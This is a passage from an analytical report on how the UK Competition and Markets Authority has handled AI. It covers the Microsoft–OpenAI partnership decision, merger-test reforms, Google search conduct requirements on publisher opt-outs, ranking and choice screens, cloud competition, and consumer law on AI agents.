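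The CMA found that Microsoft did not "currently" have de facto control over OpenAI, and inferred that no change of control had taken place. That inference is open to objection because Microsoft could in principle have gained control in late 2023 and lost it in January 2025. The CMA did not say what it would have decided under the partnership's terms a year earlier.

The CMA might well have decided the same without the new compute terms. Most of its evidence of OpenAI's independence, including the events of November 2023, the outside investors and ChatGPT Enterprise, came before them. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want those terms, since it needed more compute. If the inquiry did encourage Microsoft to loosen its hold on OpenAI, competition gained something a regulator might have sought as a remedy. But a remedy would have bound Microsoft, whereas the companies can renegotiate a contract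 whenever they like. The CMA partly guarded against this by limiting its decision to the partnership "in its current form".

The CMA conceded that there was no "bright line" between influence and control, and placed both on a spectrum. The difference between influencing a policy and determining it is clear enough in the abstract, but harder to apply to a partner that supplies the money, the computers and the route to market. At phase 1 the CMA needed only to believe that a relevant merger situation "may be" the case, and critics could reasonably argue that the extensive evidence of influence met that low standard. Outsiders cannot settle the point, because the redactions cover much of what Microsoft did.

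Even when the CMA applies them correctly, the levels also allow an investor to cross the lowest threshold while a developer is too small to review, and then deepen its influence for years without creating a new merger, as long as it stops short of control. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion, and OpenAI went from having nothing on sale in the UK to supplying the country's most popular chatbot. None of that growth counted as a new merger because it all took place within one level of control.

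### Growth policy and the change of chair

The decision also came at a politically awkward time. The government had asked regulators for ideas to stimulate economic growth. Unhappy with the CMA's response, it removed the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January 2025. The Chancellor said Bokkerink did not share "the strategic direction that this government are taking", according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, replaced him as interim chair. In February the government told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions".

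Rosa Curling, co-executive director of the digital rights campaign group Foxglove, told the BBC that the CMA had delayed the decision for over a year and then, within weeks of the new chair's arrival, had found that "everything was absolutely fine all along". She said that large technology firms had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator.

The CMA referred the BBC to Bamford's post. In it, Bamford acknowledged how long the case had taken, explained that the partnership had kept changing while the CMA was examining it, and wrote that the CMA had to work within the merger rules Parliament had set. Curling's summary was unfair to the decision in one respect, because the CMA had expressly declined to say that everything was fine.

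The BBC did not report a government reply to Foxglove. Ministers have since defended the CMA's independence in more general terms. *Refining our competition regime*, a January 2026 consultation by the Department for Business and Trade, called the independence of the CMA's decisions "vital" and promised to safeguard it.

The undisputed sequence of events does not prove that the change of chair caused the result. The CMA had already found under Bokkerink that it could not review the Mistral and Anthropic partnerships. When it declined to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in February 2023, it gave the same central reason as in its later decision, that Microsoft's influence dated from 2019. Bamford signed the decision, and senior staff usually take phase 1 decisions. The new compute terms explain the timing at least as well as the new chair does, because Microsoft announced them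 only six weeks before the decision.

None of this rules out political pressure. The Mistral case was easy by comparison, so it is weak evidence of how the CMA would use its discretion in a close case. Bamford's post also said that "pace matters to business confidence and investment", which was the government's language. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* describes Bokkerink's removal as a clear message to the CMA to encourage growth, and as the trigger for many changes in its policy and procedures. After this message, the CMA had less reason to stretch an uncertain test to keep a case open. The accusation would be much stronger with evidence that staff had been heading towards a different conclusion before January, but Foxglove's case, as the BBC reported it, rested on timing.

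### What happened after the decision

When the CMA closed the case, OpenAI had announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares and a stated public purpose. The CMA noted that it did not know when this would happen or how large Microsoft's stake would be. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, and the two companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27%. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over compute, and OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

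Because Microsoft already had material influence, the new stake would matter to the CMA only if, together with everything else, it gave Microsoft de facto control. Some of the new terms made that more likely and others less likely. As of June 2026, the CMA's case page listed nothing after the publication of the full decision in April 2025, so the CMA had not reopened the case. It may still have considered the restructuring, since it had considered the 2023 contracts without opening a case.

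The government meanwhile reconsidered the merger tests, though mainly because businesses found them too broad. Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026) explains that a buyer with a small stake and a board seat may find it hard to rule out CMA jurisdiction. Many other countries review a deal only if the buyer gains "decisive influence". In 2025 the CMA consulted on clearer guidance about material influence and share of supply under the existing law, and it issued the revised guidance that October.

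The January 2026 consultation went further by proposing closed lists of the factors that the CMA may consider under both tests and when assessing de facto control. The government wants to remove the open-ended wording that gives the CMA wide discretion over shares of supply, according to Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*. The CMA supports "the vast majority" of the package in its response to the government, *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*.

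Law firms disagreed about how much would change. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* argues that the CMA has stretched the tests to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK, and that the proposals do not go far enough. Norton Rose Fulbright expected little practical difference because so many factors would stay on the lists. For AI partnerships, the effect would depend on whether the lists still included commercial dependence, such as reliance on one supplier's compute. Without it, the CMA would lose the approach it had developed for Mistral and applied to OpenAI. But clearer lists would not have solved the problem in the OpenAI case, where everyone eventually accepted that Microsoft had material influence and the CMA was years too late to review it.

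Under the same package, committees of CMA board members and outside experts would replace the independent panel in deciding phase 2 cases, the most serious ones. The government argues that this would make decisions more consistent and the board more accountable. Norton Rose Fulbright reports concerns that political considerations could influence decisions, or appear to, and A&O Shearman thought the removal of the chair a year earlier would not help allay those concerns. The business secretary already appoints the members of both the panel and the board, so the panel is not fully insulated from ministers either. Companies could still appeal to a tribunal.

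In May 2026 the UK government confirmed that it would legislate. *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026) list a Competition Reform Bill that would clarify the jurisdiction tests and give the board its new role, with safeguards to keep decisions "independent of government".

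## How did the CMA apply the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act to AI?

The digital markets rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which came into force in January 2025, let the CMA act on power that a firm already has. The CMA can use these rules without a deal, so the questions about control that decided most of the merger cases do not arise. It first designates a firm as having strategic market status (SMS) in a particular digital activity. It can then impose rules, called conduct requirements, on how the firm conducts that activity.

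### How strategic market status works

The CMA's *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* (2025) sets out the test. Only firms with turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can qualify. The CMA must show that the firm has substantial and entrenched market power in the activity, looking at least five years ahead, and that it holds a "position of strategic significance". Any one of four facts is enough for strategic significance:

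- the firm is very large in the activity;
- a significant number of other firms use the activity in their own business;
- the firm could extend its power from there into other activities;
- the firm can determine or substantially influence how other firms behave.

The activity must also have a link to the UK. The CMA describes the activity and does not have to define a market by testing which products customers would switch between. This helps with AI because a search engine that is turning into a chatbot is hard to place within fixed market boundaries.

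The CMA has nine months to investigate and can extend this by three for special reasons, as Pinsent Masons notes. It must consult the public before designating a firm. A designation normally lasts five years and does not imply wrongdoing. Conduct requirements do not follow automatically. The CMA must consult on each one separately and show that it is a proportionate way to secure fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaching a requirement, and add daily penalties while the breach continues.

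### Which of Google's AI products the designation covered

The CMA opened its first investigation under the Act on 14 January 2025, into Google's search engine and the advertising that pays for it. It designated Google on 10 October. Google handled more than 90% of general searches in the UK. Bing, its largest traditional rival, had less than 5%, and no traditional rival had gained materially on Google for at least fifteen years. Over 200,000 UK firms together spent more than £10 billion on Google's search advertising in a year.

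AI was the main reason to doubt that this would last. ChatGPT received one to two billion UK queries in June 2025. Google Search received five to ten a day per person in the country, or roughly 10 to 20 billion a month, so ChatGPT already had between a twentieth and a fifth of Google's volume. But people also ask ChatGPT to draft emails and write code. To exclude such uses, the CMA counted only "grounded" AI queries, in which the chatbot looked up search results before answering, and found that these were few compared with Google's searches.

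This measure probably understates the competition a little, because a chatbot can also answer a factual question from what its model learned in training, without the user needing to search. But the CMA also based its conclusion on Google's distribution agreements, which made it hard for others to reach users, its far larger store of data, and its ability to add AI to a search engine that nearly everyone already used. Many of the barriers that had held back Bing would also hold back a chatbot.

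The designation covers Google Search and everything it returns, including AI Overviews, the generated summaries on the results page, and AI Mode, a tab for longer AI answers, which launched in the UK in July 2025. Google accepted that both were part of general search. The CMA left out Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini assistant. It found that search results were only one of Gemini's many inputs and that only some people used Gemini like a search engine. The market for assistants was also still small and changing quickly.

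The CMA's reasoning is defensible but a little awkward, because the same decision cited Gemini as one way Google could keep rival assistants from becoming a serious constraint. Google has since made the two products more alike. In May 2026 it redesigned its search box and made it easier to continue from a search into a conversation in AI Mode. The CMA can add Gemini's search uses to the designation later, after another consultation, and it can sometimes impose rules that reach beyond the designated activity, as it did in its first conduct requirement.

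### Publishers' content in AI answers

Google uses a program called a crawler to copy web pages for its search index. It had also been using that content in its AI products. Most publishers depend on search traffic and cannot realistically block the crawler, so they had little say over the AI use. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to give them a separate choice about AI use. It also proposed requirements on ranking, choice screens and data portability. In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (2026), Google called some of the package disproportionate and warned of harm to users, publishers and its own investment in the UK. In March Google nevertheless announced that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search.

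The CMA imposed the publisher requirement on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must:

- let publishers withhold content that it collected for search from both the training and the grounding of its AI;
- offer the grounding control within search for whole sections of a site and for single pages;
- explain how it uses the content, and give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with it in AI features;
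- take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, with a clear route to the source;
- not push a publisher down the ordinary search results for opting out.

The controls on training and grounding also apply to AI products outside search, including the Gemini chatbot, even though the designation does not cover it. Google therefore cannot use its power in search to take content for Gemini from publishers who have refused. These controls concern AI output that Google shows to people in the UK.

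The CMA's original proposal did not cover fine-tuning within search, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. During the consultation, many publishers said Google could use this gap to get round an opt-out. Google replied that fine-tuning had nothing to do with lost traffic, and that excluding content from it could make its models worse at ranking that content. The CMA thought the risk to ranking was manageable and included fine-tuning, according to its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Google does not have to remove material that its models absorbed before the publisher opted out.

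Google also opposed page-level controls, arguing that they would require constant re-crawling and give users an inconsistent service. The CMA had seen no evidence that crawling would increase, and pointed out that Google already offered similar controls for other purposes. Google eventually confirmed that page-level controls were feasible but said it needed nine months to build them.

Many publishers wanted to decide separately on training, fine-tuning and grounding, and several wanted to appear in AI Overviews but not AI Mode, or the reverse. Google objected that a publisher could then "free-ride" by staying in the answers while refusing to let its content train the models that write them. The CMA declined the publishers' requests, mainly because it thought so many options would make the controls too complicated. It also let Google use open-source datasets even if they contain pages a publisher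 has withheld, reasoning that such datasets are available to anyone. Many publishers objected to this exception, which is the clearest gap in the opt-out.

Another disagreement was over whether Google should face rules that its AI rivals do not. The International Centre for Law and Economics, a research centre, warned that Google would need effective consent for grounding while other developers remained subject only to copyright law. The CMA answered that the requirement dealt with Google's power in search and was independent of the government's work on copyright. Other developers cannot threaten a publisher's search traffic in the same way, which is a reasonable ground for treating Google differently, but the requirement gives publishers no new protection against those developers.

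An opt-out may not get publishers paid. The CMA expects it to strengthen their position in negotiations, but refusing gives a publisher leverage only if Google cannot easily replace the content. If one newspaper withholds its report of an election, Google can summarise another's. Page-level controls may help, because a publisher can withhold its exclusive articles and leave the rest in. Some publishers feared that AI Overviews had become too prominent to leave, and asked the CMA to move faster on fair payment terms. The CMA promised only to bring forward further measures "if needed".

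### Ranking and the choice of a search service

Two more requirements followed on 17 June 2026. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including within its AI features. According to the CMA's announcement, the other gave legal force to Google's existing tool for moving users' data to other services.

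| Requirement on Google search | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publisher controls | In force since 3 December 2026, with page-level controls due by 3 March 2027 |
| Fair ranking | Imposed on 17 June 2026 |
| Data portability | Imposed on 17 June 2026 |
| Choice screens | Second consultation closed, final decision expected by the end of 2026 |

The choice screens took longer because the CMA changed its mind about AI. A choice screen asks people to pick a search service when they first use an Android phone or the Chrome browser. In September 2026 the CMA (2026) proposed letting assistants such as ChatGPT appear on the screen if they met technical and security criteria. Google would have to prompt users about their choice every year, and any service on the screen would have to attribute publishers' content fairly.

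OpenAI had argued for broader criteria, pointing out that Google's own search service already ran on AI models (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants*). Four respondents, including the Guardian's owner, replied that if Gemini was not a search service under the designation, other assistants should not count as search services either. The News Media Association, which represents news publishers, also feared that the screen would send readers to assistants that refer few people to websites and do not have to respect opt-outs.

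The charge of inconsistency has some force, but the two decisions have different purposes. Designation identifies where Google has entrenched power, whereas a choice screen is meant to let challengers in, and excluding the most popular ones would defeat that purpose. The publishers' worry about traffic is more serious, because the attribution rule would secure them a link that users might not follow. The CMA published the responses on 26 October and was still analysing them (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026).

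### Assistants on phones

Later in October 2025 the CMA also designated Apple and Google for their mobile platforms (operating systems, browsers and app stores), as Macfarlanes' *The CMA's SMS investigations into Apple and Google* explains. Because the test covers the next five years, the CMA had to consider whether AI could reduce the two firms' power over mobile platforms in that time, and it thought this unlikely.

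A rival AI assistant that cannot use the same phone functions as the phone maker's own will be less useful, however good its model is. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* lists interoperable access to Apple's iOS and iPadOS functions among the regulator's steps in 2026. Macfarlanes describes the early mobile measures as a mixture of proposed requirements and unexpected voluntary commitments from both firms. Commitments can take effect sooner than formal rules, but they are weaker if a firm changes its mind.

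### Cloud computing and Microsoft's software

The CMA came closest to formally testing its fear about access to compute in its market investigation into cloud services. The independent group that ran the investigation reported on 31 July 2025 that competition was not working well. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of UK customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Fees for moving data out and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching, and Microsoft's licensing terms disadvantaged rival providers when customers wanted to run Microsoft software on those providers' clouds. Demand for AI had brought in new suppliers of specialised chips, but the group did not think this had changed the two leaders' position.

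The group recommended that the CMA prioritise SMS investigations of Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services, rather than imposing remedies itself. Such investigations would allow the CMA to set rules for those two firms and adjust them as the market changed. The recommendation was not binding, and by the summer of 2026 the CMA had not followed it for Amazon. On 3 June that year, the CMA counted four SMS investigations since the regime began, into Google, Apple and Microsoft.

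The Microsoft investigation concerns its business software, including the Copilot assistant. It follows up the CMA's main example from April 2024 of a firm using established products to spread its AI. It could also address the licensing problem, which starts with the software, but it is a less direct way to make compute cheaper or more open. In September the CMA had not yet reached a decision on Microsoft, and its three designations were still all in search and mobile platforms. It must decide by early March 2027 under the nine-month limit, unless it extends the investigation.

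### Would the new merger thresholds have caught Amazon and Anthropic?

The Act also changed the size tests for mergers from 1 January 2025. A deal can now qualify in any of three ways:

1. The target's UK turnover exceeds £100 million, up from £70 million.
2. The deal meets the existing 25% share of supply test, and at least one party has UK turnover above £10 million.
3. One party has at least 33% of the supply of some goods or services and UK turnover above £350 million, and the other has a link to the UK, such as customers there.

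The last test is new and does not require the two companies to overlap. Parliament meant it for cases where a powerful firm buys a small company that might have become a rival, or one that makes a product the firm's rivals need.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic met neither of the old size tests, and it would also have failed the first two new tests, which are stricter. It would probably have met the third. Amazon's UK turnover is many times £350 million, and Anthropic had British customers. Amazon also needed a 33% share of supply of some good or service. Its published share of cloud infrastructure was a range of 30% to 40%, which doesn't show whether it reached 33%, but the CMA could have considered a narrower part of cloud services or online retail instead.

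Even if the deal had met the thresholds, which measure only its size, the CMA would still have had to decide a question it had avoided: whether Amazon had at least material influence over Anthropic. It was far from certain to find such influence, given that it found none in Google's similar partnership.

The new test would have made less difference to the other partnerships, with Google, Mistral and OpenAI, because those cases did not meet the control requirement, rather than the size requirement.

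The Act separately requires designated firms to report certain deals before completing them, because the CMA might otherwise not hear of them in time. The duty covers deals worth at least £25 million that take the firm's share of a company with UK links to 15%, or above 25% or 50%. After reporting a deal, the firm must wait five working days before completing it. The report gives the CMA notice but no extra power to intervene.

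Even this duty may not cover many AI partnerships. Google became subject to it in October 2025, but its stake in Anthropic was reportedly about 14%, with a cap of 15%, so its further investment in 2026 apparently did not have to cross the duty's first threshold. Microsoft's stake of about 27% in OpenAI is well above that threshold, but Microsoft had not been designated when it received the shares, and Amazon has not been designated either.

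### Consumer law and AI agents

The Act's consumer powers have the widest reach, because they apply to businesses of any size. Since 6 April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without first taking it to court as it previously had to. The law applies in the same way whether an employee or an AI model misleads the customer, so even a small retailer can be fined if its chatbot misleads customers.

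In March 2026 the CMA published guidance for businesses that use AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as refunds and purchases with little supervision. Under the guidance, a business is responsible for its agent's conduct much as it is for its staff's, even if another company supplied the agent. This addresses the attempts to disclaim responsibility that worried the CMA in 2024. The rule should be fairly easy to apply when a chatbot invents a refund policy, but it is harder to apply when an agent shops for a customer, because the customer may never see the options the agent rejected and so cannot easily tell whether a seller paid for the recommendation.

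In November 2025, the CMA opened its first eight investigations under its new powers. They concerned online pricing and sales tactics, such as late-added fees and misleading countdown timers, and none was about an AI product.
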